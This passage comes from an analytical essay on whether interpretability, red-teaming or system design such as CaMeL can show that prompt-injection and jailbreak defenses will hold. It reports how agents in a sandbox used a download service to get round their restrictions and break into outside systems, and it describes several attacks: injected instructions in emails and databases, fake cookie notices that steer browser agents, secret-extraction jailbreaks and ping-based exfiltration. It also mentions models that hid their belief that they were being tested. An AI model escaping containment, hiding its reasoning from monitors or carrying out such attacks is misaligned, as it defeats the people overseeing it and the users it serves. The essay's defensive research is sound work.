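Attackers choose the inputs a defense will face, and an attacker who understands the defense will look for inputs that avoid whatever step made it work. Extrapolation from rats to people avoids this problem, because people did not evolve to differ from rats at exactly the step that makes a chemical dangerous. A defense's past success against new attacks is therefore a weaker guide to its future success than a similar record across animal species is to a chemical's effect on people.

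A new attack may also succeed while leaving the known mechanism intact. In the early twentieth century, Nikolai Anitschkow showed that dietary cholesterol hardens arteries in rabbits, and that the responsible mechanism also occurs in people. But rats and some other omnivores did not show the effect, probably because a second mechanism counteracts the first. Williamson thinks Anitschkow had not established that dietary cholesterol hardens people's arteries, since people might have had the second mechanism too. Extrapolation requires all the relevant mechanisms to be similar in both cases. Similarly, a filter that recognizes malicious commands could keep recognizing them as well as before while an attacker succeeds by splitting a command into pieces that are harmless on their own.

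### Recognition and memorization

Ye and colleagues contrast recognizing where a command came from with memorizing familiar attacks. This contrast poses a prediction problem of this kind. Suppose a recognizer and a memorizer each block 98% of familiar injections, but when the wording is new, the recognizer still blocks 98% and the memorizer blocks 30%. A buyer has one of these models and doesn't know which.

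Testing it on more familiar injections won't help. Let R stand for "this is the recognizer" and M for "this is the memorizer". By Bayes' theorem,

P(R | results) / P(M | results) = [P(R) / P(M)] × [P(results | R) / P(results | M)].

Both models behave the same way on familiar attacks, so the last ratio is 1 for any number of these tests. If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, they are still equally likely after a thousand tests. The buyer should then expect a new injection to have a 36% chance of succeeding, the average of 2% and 70%, although the measured rate is 2%.

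Testing with ten newly worded injections would distinguish the recognizer from the memorizer much better. The recognizer would block all ten with a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and the memorizer with a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. The buyer can therefore tell the two models apart without looking inside either.

But a real model might be of a third kind, one that has memorized a broader pattern that also covers the ten new injections, such as any request to send a file to an outside address. Further tests could rule out that pattern but not a still broader one. Each round of testing rules out some kinds of memorization, but the buyer wants to know that the wording doesn't matter at all.

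Evidence of mechanism could in principle support that conclusion. Let s be the model's internal record of where a command came from. The recognizer resists new attacks if two claims are true:

1. Whether the model obeys an injected command depends only on s.
2. Nothing an attacker writes can change s.

If both claims hold, rewording cannot help the attacker. Researchers could test the first with activation patching and the second by varying the words and measuring s. The work on role confusion is evidence against the second claim for the models it covered, because a text's style affected which role those models assigned to it.

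Both claims are about every text an attacker could write, but researchers can check only some of them, so they face the extrapolator's circle again. Steel's solution depends on knowing which stages are likely to differ, and biologists infer much of this from what they already know about related species. Interpretability researchers have much less prior knowledge to use, although they can concentrate on the kinds of text most likely to alter s.

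### A test with 35 kinds of jailbreak

Predictions about new attacks would be easier if all jailbreaks worked similarly inside a model. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "universality hypothesis" and tests it on 10,800 jailbreak attempts. The attempts used 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. An automated grader judged which attempts succeeded.

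They then trained probes on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it began to answer, to predict whether an attack would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that could pick up more complicated patterns. When the training examples included every attack method, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% accurate on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

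In the harder test, the researchers left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training examples in turn and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and the probes often did worse than guessing. Accuracy stayed higher only on a Mistral model that had no safety training.

An earlier version by Kirch, Field and Casper (2024) gives more detailed figures for one model, Google's Gemma 7B. Half of the examples in each test were successful attacks.

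| Probe | Accuracy on known methods | Average accuracy on a method left out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% | 64% |
| Small neural network | 87% | 59% |

This is good evidence that a developer should not rely on such a probe to predict whether an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak will work. Kirch and colleagues also conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features inside the model. The evidence for this is weaker, because the probes may have learned to identify the method.

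On Gemma, one method succeeded 83% of the time and another 66%, but most succeeded less than 10%. A classifier using only the method behind each prompt could have predicted success for the eight or nine best methods and failure for the rest. This would have been right about 78% of the time on known methods if the researchers drew the failed attempts at random. The shortcut would not have helped when every test example came from the same unseen method. Part of the drop in accuracy could therefore have occurred even if all jailbreaks worked the same way. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures from each method would remove this problem.

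The probes had still detected something that affects behavior. Kirch, Field and Casper altered Gemma's activations to change the neural network probe's reading. Pushing them toward "successful jailbreak" raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 17% to 74%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 6%. So a feature can strongly affect behavior and still be a poor guide to unfamiliar attacks. Changing a model's activations can show what causes a behavior in one setting, but a new attack may produce the same behavior through a different mechanism.

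### One behavior, many internal states

Many different patterns of activation in a neural network may lead to the same answer. This resembles what philosophers of mind call *multiple realizability*, the idea that different physical states can produce the same mental state. An octopus might feel pain, for instance, although its nervous system is very different from ours.

Simple geometry shows why this matters for defenses. Gemma 7B represents each token at each layer as a list h of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that, for fixed vectors u and w, the model complies with a harmful request when u·h exceeds one threshold, and a monitor raises an alarm when w·h exceeds another. Unless u and w point in the same direction, some values of h lead to compliance without setting off the alarm. Even with u·h and w·h fixed, h can still vary in 3,070 other directions.

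Attackers who can only send text may be unable to reach one of these states, since they can't set activations directly and perhaps no text produces the state they need. But attackers have already evaded defenses that read internal states by finding inputs that cause the harmful behavior while the monitored activations look harmless.

One part of a network may also make up for the loss of another. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) note in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. If engineers disable a component that a jailbreak relies on, that jailbreak may fail, but another attack may get the same result through other components. To predict that blocking a mechanism will stop attacks in general, engineers would need to know that every successful attack depends on it.

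Attackers may have few routes to some behaviors, but this has to be tested. It would be evidence of this if blocking one internal state stopped several unrelated kinds of attack. Kirch and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should not assume the routes are few.

### How far can we trust the explanations?

People disagree about how reliably researchers can find out what is happening inside a model, though so far we have assumed that they can. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for more work on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. He was optimistic about having an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

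Hendrycks and Hiscott replied the next month. They argue that models are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracking molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out almost everything, including the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

The comparison with the weather is a reason to doubt that we can explain a model completely, but predicting how a defense will behave may require far less. Forecasters can use pressure and temperature to predict a storm, and engineers might use a few internal states to predict whether an attack will succeed. The argument about unusual cases is more serious, because a jailbreak is an unusual case that someone has searched for. An explanation that is correct for 99% of ordinary prompts could be wrong for nearly all successful attacks.

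Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, including findings that extrapolated poorly. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months identifying the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task. Those components explained the model's behavior less well when the task's format changed slightly.

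Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing how individual components produce them. Circuit Breakers, which Hendrycks helped develop, takes this approach. Its poor results against multi-turn attacks suggest that studying a model at a higher level doesn't avoid the problem of extrapolating from known attacks to new ones.

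Interpretability researchers have made similar criticisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, cautions that probes find correlations and need carefully chosen data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares the field with brain imaging, where researchers once scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis at the time found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The paper reports that several interpretability methods, including probes, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

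The same network can also have more than one credible explanation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behavior. A third study later found that both were partly right, but their methods had made the results hard to compare. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared standards and a public record of replications and failed results, so that outsiders can check a claim before relying on it. Parkkinen and colleagues' proposal to grade evidence of mechanism in medicine has much the same purpose.

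Other researchers have become more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one job. A reply by testingthewaters (2026), *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but points out that outsiders don't know whether the techniques apply to models whose designs companies haven't published.

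If Cammarata is right, it will be easier to work out what a model is doing. Researchers will still have to show that a neuron has the same function on ordinary text as on text an attacker has written to disrupt it. The small pixel changes that fool image classifiers are a reason not to assume this.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted its focus from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6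 to 18 months.

Lindsey does not think interpretability has become less important. One reason is that people may catch fewer problems by reading what models write, as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way. Monitors that read activations could help, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

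These changes support part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism, since neither team expects a complete account of a large model soon. But the critics' claim that the returns on this research have been "roughly nonexistent" is hard to defend when Anthropic uses such monitors on its products. A tool can find real problems in a model even if it can't predict how the model will respond to every new attack.

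### Predictions that present tools support

Like other reasoning about mechanisms, interpretability is more useful for predicting that a defense will fail than that it will hold. For example, researchers who know about role confusion would expect that attacks imitating the model's own reasoning can succeed, as Ye and colleagues' attack did.

We learn much less from finding no problem than from finding one. Henry (2026) reports in *Whatever the Odds* that Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that interpretability can show when a model has bad intentions, "but failure to do so tells us little." The same seems true of weaknesses in a defense. If researchers find none, the defense may have none, or their tools may be unable to detect the one that matters.

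Current tools can also help rank variations on a known attack against a particular model. Probes did this fairly well in Kirch and colleagues' tests when the training data included the attack method, and Userness helped predict which framings of an injected command would succeed. But these predictions were about familiar attacks in a familiar setting. Yu and colleagues' interventions failed to carry over between applications, which is a reason not to assume the predictions would hold even for the same model with different tools.

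Interpretability can also be used to work out why a new attack succeeded. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. One language model writes a description of the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so, and they supported these findings with other methods.

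That support was necessary because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. If the tool described a model's state during a jailbreak as "the user is a safety researcher with permission", engineers would have a hypothesis about why the jailbreak worked, which they could test by removing that impression from the prompt or the activations. But they would not learn from the description what other impressions an attacker could create.

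None of these methods can yet reliably estimate how often an untried kind of attack would succeed, or show that no such attack would succeed.

### Testing an explanation in advance

Researchers could test whether interpretability helps with new attacks by making predictions before the attacks happen. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change at Google DeepMind, Nanda recommends judging interpretability by tasks with measurable results on today's models. Forecasting new attacks would be a suitable task.

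The explanation should first pass some basic checks. Lan and colleagues list several common mistakes in interpretability research and ways to catch them. The table shows how four of these apply to the claim that a model resists injections because it recognizes their source.

| Possible mistake | Check |
|---|---|
| The explanation fits only the data that suggested it. | Measure the internal record of source on new kinds of text and in other applications. |
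| The researchers chose favorable examples. | Use a random sample of injections and report the ones that don't fit. |
| The method finds patterns in anything. | Repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, or with the labels shuffled. |
| The internal record is only a correlate. | Change it without changing the words, and see whether the model's behavior changes. |

The forecasting test itself could then work as follows:

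1. One team studies the defended model's internals and writes down its explanation. After that, it may not revise it.
2. A second team may send the model as many prompts as the first, but cannot look inside.
3. An independent group develops, say, 20 new kinds of attack, without seeing either team's work.
4. Both teams read descriptions of the attacks and give a probability that each will succeed within a fixed budget of time and queries.
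5. The independent group carries out the attacks.

The second team is needed because good forecasts alone would not show that interpretability had helped. An experienced red-teamer might predict the results just as well from the model's past answers.

A standard way to score forecasts is the Brier score. If a team gave attack i the probability pᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, the score for n attacks is

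(1/n) × [(p₁ − y₁)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²],

and lower is better. Suppose 6 of the 20 attacks succeed. A team that gave every attack a 30% chance would score 0.21. A team that gave 80% to the attacks that succeeded and 10% to those that failed would score 0.019.

The relevant sample size is the number of *kinds* of attack, and twenty kinds are enough to detect only a large advantage. If the two teams were equally good, there would be about a 4% chance that one or the other forecast better on at least 15 of the 20.

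A further round should use adaptive attackers who have read the explanation. Suppose the first team said that the model resists injections because it internally records where they came from. If an attack succeeds by changing that record, the explanation may be correct, but the attacker can control the state that the defense depends on. If an attack succeeds while the record is still correct, the model must be obeying for some other reason, and the explanation is incomplete. Engineers could not distinguish these cases by the attack success rate alone, but they would need to protect the record in the first case and look for what else made the model obey in the second.

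Researchers could try an easier version with past attacks. They would build an explanation using only attacks published before a certain date, then use it to forecast how well the following year's attacks would work. The main danger is that knowledge of the later attacks would influence the explanation, so the people building it should ideally not have followed the field during that year.

A team that did well in several such tests would have earned some trust in its forecasts, just as an effect seen in many species is likely to appear in another. That trust would be greatest for attacks like those tested and for attackers of similar skill. The developer would also have to recheck the explanation after retraining the model, because the new weights might work differently.

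## Can a defense be trusted because of how the surrounding system is built?

Nobody can yet examine a neural network and show that it will resist every wording of an attack. But a defense can also rely on ordinary code. For example, an assistant's software can give it no way to send email. People understand this kind of defense because they built it, so they can tell that even an attack nobody has thought of yet won't make the assistant send an email.

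### One email task in CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant into two models: a planner that can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a reader that processes untrusted text but has no tools.

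Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a simple task. A user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The planner sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
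2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The reader extracts an address from the email. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address, and labels it as untrusted too, because it came from untrusted text.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, which allows email only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the software can ask the user to approve it.

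Suppose the latest email is from an attacker and contains a command to forward the whole inbox. The planner never reads the command, and its program has no step that forwards anything. Even if the reader follows the command, it can only return an address. If it returns the attacker's address, the policy holds the message back until the user approves it. If the user carelessly approves it, the attacker receives only a reminder about a meeting.

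The labels matter more when the message is sensitive. If the user had asked the assistant to send Bob a confidential document, a fixed plan alone would not have stopped the attacker from redirecting it by supplying a false address. The CaMeL paper describes this flaw in Willison's original proposal, and CaMeL adds the labels and policies to fix it.

### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the protection that comes from the fixed plan *control-flow integrity*. Write q for the user's request, u for all the untrusted text that the system reads while carrying it out, and π(q) for the planner's program. The property is then

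tool calls made ⊆ tool calls written in π(q), for every u.

Untrusted text can affect which branch of the program runs and what values go into a call, but it can't add a call. The policies then limit those values. They might forbid sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it.

The claim covers every u, meaning every text an attacker could write, and the evidence for it is the structure of the software. An attack success rate is an average over only the attacks that somebody tried. Role confusion suggests that the wording of a text can change a network's internal record of who wrote it. CaMeL keeps that record as a label in the interpreter's memory, where the wording of an email has no effect on it.

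*L3M* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for an agent that sorts bug reports from the public. A separate model reads each report and answers one fixed question with "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the agent sees only that answer. Each report can therefore pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information to the agent, provided the timing and failures of the call to the separate model reveal nothing more. A tester can also try all three answers, which would be impossible with every bug report the agent might otherwise read.

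These guarantees are conditional. CaMeL's holds only if the user's request is honest, the interpreter labels data correctly, and the model has no other route to the tools. Its policies must also forbid the right actions. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a design for agents that operate a computer through its screen, has a proof covering every adaptive attacker in a defined class. But the proof holds only if two components of the system are secure at every step, so anyone relying on it has to check that those components are secure in the real system.

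### Gaps between the design and the system

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in CaMeL by studying how its interpreter tracks data. The first can occur when a program skips a step. Suppose a program starts by marking a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the customer's secret account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the removal, so the interpreter still treats the mark as public, and a later step can send an email that depends on it.

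The other leak is in the code around the interpreter, which tries again when an attempt fails. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each failure can reveal one bit, and enough attempts can reveal all of it. An attacker can't write the planner's program, and so can't readily exploit either leak. But both leaks show that CaMeL's policies guarantee less than they seem to. Its designers had not proved a theorem that would have ruled such leaks out.

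Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the records to an outside address. The coordinator included the summary, which carried the instruction, in its message to the agent that handles notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, then planned and sent the email. Every agent followed its own plan, but the untrusted text was treated as trusted after one agent passed it to another.

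Their solution is to pass instructions and data between agents separately. They tested it with 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. Attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of tasks without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the new arrangement. By the rule of three, zero successes in 949 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3% on any one model. The design supports a stronger claim, that no attack can succeed by this route however it is worded, provided that the interpreter keeps instructions and data separate. In some cases the interpreter may fail to do this, because the new version inherits the first of the leaks that Garby and colleagues found.

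A plan can also be so broad that the guarantee offers little protection. One task in AgentDojo, the test environment with simulated applications, tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' tests with the policies switched off, the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. An attacker who controlled the file could then use any tool without adding a call to the plan.

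Browser agents face a similar problem on a smaller scale, because their plans need branches for whatever might appear on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls attacks on these branches *branch steering*. The plans of the paper's agent included a routine step for closing cookie notices. An attacker could draw a fake one inside an advertisement, and the agent would click on it and go to the attacker's site. It is hard to write a policy for these agents because "click at this position" may mean logging in on one page and deleting a file on another.

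### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, in a programming language whose security properties they proved with the proof checker Lean. They compared Randori with CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, running each task three times. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that failed |
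|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |

Turning on CaMeL's policies reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped only a handful of additional attacks. The policies stopped so few partly because the attacks came from a fixed list, and two-thirds of the task-attack combinations needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include. CaMeL's fixed plan blocks those attacks without the policies. Policies would matter more against attackers who targeted the values in a planned call. The size of the drop in completed tasks is also uncertain because there were only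 16 different tasks.

Randori completes more tasks because its planner can approve certain untrusted data in advance, such as the contents of a bill. In 1,296 attacked runs on three models, it failed only twice, both times on the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. When Garby and colleagues removed the planner's ability to approve untrusted data, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer make payments based on any file, because no label can separate a genuine bill from a forged one that arrives in the same way.

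CaMeL's rigidity also prevents agents from completing some tasks when its policies are off. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes the same point about software engineering, where an agent must keep revising its approach as it sees results.

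The losses are larger for agents that work through a screen. Foerster and colleagues report in their abstract that their design retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but for that figure they counted a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. The figure for a single attempt was 28%.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on five models with an adaptive automated attacker. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the models. Attacks generally worked best when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list at this address". With no defense, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on such tasks and 43.3% when the user had specified everything. A planner also can't write a useful program in advance for tasks that leave the choice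 of action to outside text.

Newer designs try to reduce the drawbacks. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which the model may change its plan as it goes but sees sensitive data only as reference numbers with short summaries. A separate program carries out external actions only if they exactly match a request that the policy approved. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, this design lowered the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.64%, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed from 70.1% to 60.8%. Ma and Schmid don't claim that every action the policy allows is one the user wanted.

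### A filter that looks for known strings

Ordinary code can also check what a model writes. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine defense configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Several of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells such testing. The team put three secrets, including a login token, into the system message of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An automated attacker then posed as a user and tried to extract them. It sent ten messages per round and improved the most successful ones for the next. These attacks are jailbreaks because the attacker was working against the developer, although Deep and colleagues call them prompt injections.

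The table shows when each defense first allowed a severe leak, one that scored at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defense | Round of first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's message for attacks | 39 |
| Security rules in the system message | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the system message above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
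| Filtering the output | None in 500 |
| All of these together | None in 500 |

The output filter blocks any reply that contains strings from the system message. Deep and colleagues repeated the tests of the last two configurations and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. When they removed the filter from the full combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.1, too low to include any of the secrets. The remaining defenses therefore did better together than the table might suggest.

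The filter's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. The filter searched replies for strings from the system message, and the scoring counted a leak only if it found such strings. A working filter was therefore almost certain to record zero leaks, however clever the attacks were. The test shows that the filter ran as coded, but not that it prevented the secrets from leaking.

Neither the filter nor the scoring would detect the token if a model put spaces between its characters, encoded it or described it in other words. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this, and they didn't test attacks spread over several messages. Exact strings are a surrogate for the information in them, as extra heartbeats were for the risk of death. Because we know how the filter works, we know exactly what it guarantees, but its users need more than that. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out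 of the prompt altogether, which is safer because a model can't reveal a token it never receives.

### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organizations, makes a general argument for this approach. An operating system limits what each program can do and checks its requests, rather than assuming the program is harmless. The paper argues that software should treat the model in an agent the same way, because attackers have repeatedly defeated defenses that depend on a model's behavior. It recommends that a small, reliable program check every action the model proposes against an explicit policy, whether the cause is an injection, a mistake or a bad goal of the model's own.

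The paper gives three reasons to prefer such policies. People can read the rule behind each decision. They can check the rules and the software that enforces them against a specification, as well as test them. And if the enforcement works, removing a permission never allows something previously forbidden. Retraining a network, by contrast, may fix one weakness and create another.

Defenses built into the surrounding system can also fail. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran "ping" without asking. Before contacting a site, "ping" looks up the site's name on the internet, and an attacker used that lookup to send out stolen keys. In another incident, OpenAI's agents were running in isolated environments for internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards off. A shared service for downloading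 software could make internet requests for the agents, and they used it to get around the restrictions. They broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The paper replies that the systems in these incidents broke known principles, such as checking every route by which an action can happen. This is a fair defense of the principles, but a buyer has to trust a particular system, and finding every route in a large one is hard. Still, we can explain these incidents much better than most jailbreaks. Engineers could identify exactly which permission was missing from the list and close that route for every future attack.

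Mistakes in the policy itself are harder to rule out. Users give agents tasks in ordinary language, such as "handle my invoices", which a person or a model has to turn into rules about accounts and amounts. If a language model writes the rules, the system again depends on a model's judgment. Willison worries that users who have to write the rules or approve each exception will get tired and agree to everything. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that some decisions will still need a model or a person, but argues that the surrounding structure helps by making clear where those decisions occur.

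### Harms that consist of words

CaMeL trusts the user's request. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so a fixed plan would only ensure that the system did what the attacker asked.

Code can still stop a jailbreak meant to trigger an action. If a shop's payment software caps refunds at $50, no conversation with its chatbot will produce a larger one. Code can also block text the developer can list in advance, like the login token, at least when it appears verbatim. But most jailbreaks are attempts to get text that is harmful because of its meaning. Instructions for making a weapon could take the form of a story, a translation or a computer program, and no list of strings covers them all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that words like "harmful" and "sensitive" depend on context in a way that formal policy languages can't express.

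Something therefore has to judge what the text means, and at present this is usually another network, such as Anthropic's classifiers. Ordinary code can make sure the classifier checks every answer before the user sees it. This is worth verifying, because Anthropic has had a bug that let flagged text through and a period when some classifiers were off. But reading that code can't show whether the classifier will recognize a harmful answer in a form that is new to it.

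Some prompt injections also cause harm through the text a user reads. If a user asks for a summary of a product's reviews, the plan is to read the reviews, summarize them and show the result. An attacker who plants a false review can distort the summary without triggering any policy, because the plan is meant to show text to the user.

The most damaging prompt injections make an agent do something, such as send a file or move money, while most jailbreaks only make a model say something. A company can therefore trust a system to prevent specified actions under injection without understanding the model at all, if it has checked the code and the policy and can accept that the system won't be able to do some tasks. Stopping most jailbreaks still depends on what happens inside a neural network, and nobody can yet read that mechanism the way an engineer reads code.

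## How much should interpretability count next to red-teaming when a defense is certified?

Certifiers have no agreed way to judge whether a defense is good enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, describes this problem for safeguards against biological weapons, and its recommendations include making different companies' results comparable. Existing official guidance focuses mainly on testing and gives a small role to examining a model's internals.

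### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

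A company that signs the code agrees to use safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. The more its case for releasing a model depends on those measures, the more thoroughly it must test them. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and they must consider whether the measures will weaken over time. Independent evaluators normally must also run tests. The chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

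The chapter entitles evaluators to see a model's activations "as appropriate", and it lists poor explainability among possible sources of risk. A company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, but it does not have to explain why a defense stops the attacks it does.

Describing those conditions well may take some knowledge of the mechanism. A developer who knows only that one attempt in 200,000 succeeded can name obvious conditions, such as the arrival of better attackers, but knowing what the filter responds to would also let them say which kinds of text are likely to get past it.

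The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute gives red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks as examples of evidence but doesn't intend the list to be complete, so a developer could add an interpretability study. The institute also wants third parties to gather or check the evidence.

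The AI Security Institute has also published an example of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In it, an imaginary developer has red-teamers attack its safeguards, estimates how much effort a malicious person would need to evade them, and uses that estimate to work out the risk of releasing the model. The argument can be only as good as the estimate, which depends on how the red team compares with real attackers.

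The EU code also requires each company to write its own framework, which must define levels of risk, describe the safety measures the company would need at each level, and allow a safety margin in case attackers circumvent those measures. The company therefore has a good deal of freedom in choosing its evidence, though it must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

A company may also decide that its defenses aren't good enough. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with AI development. The pause is to last until the company's filters against misuse improve, so someone will have to decide what evidence would show the improvement.

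Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use a model to build a weapon depends on the developers' safeguards and "how they test them", while whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". This division fits Anthropic's own practice, since the company chose the probe in its weapons filters for its test results. Amodei also wants a law that requires testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators might be able to study a model's activations as well as its answers.

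### Approving a drug that nobody can explain

Drug regulators can approve a medicine whose mechanism is unknown, and some US drug labels state that it is. But regulators need much more than a good success rate. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) draw on Jonathan Kimmelman and Alex John London's account of how a molecule becomes a treatment. Researchers gradually work out the dose, the schedule, which other treatments to combine it with, which patients benefit, and what results to expect over what period. A doctor can then judge whether a new patient is similar enough to those in the trials.

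A certificate for a defense could be just as specific, naming the model version, the tools the model can use, and the kind of attacker and amount of effort the defense has withstood. A company that gave the model a new tool would then know that the certificate no longer covered its system.

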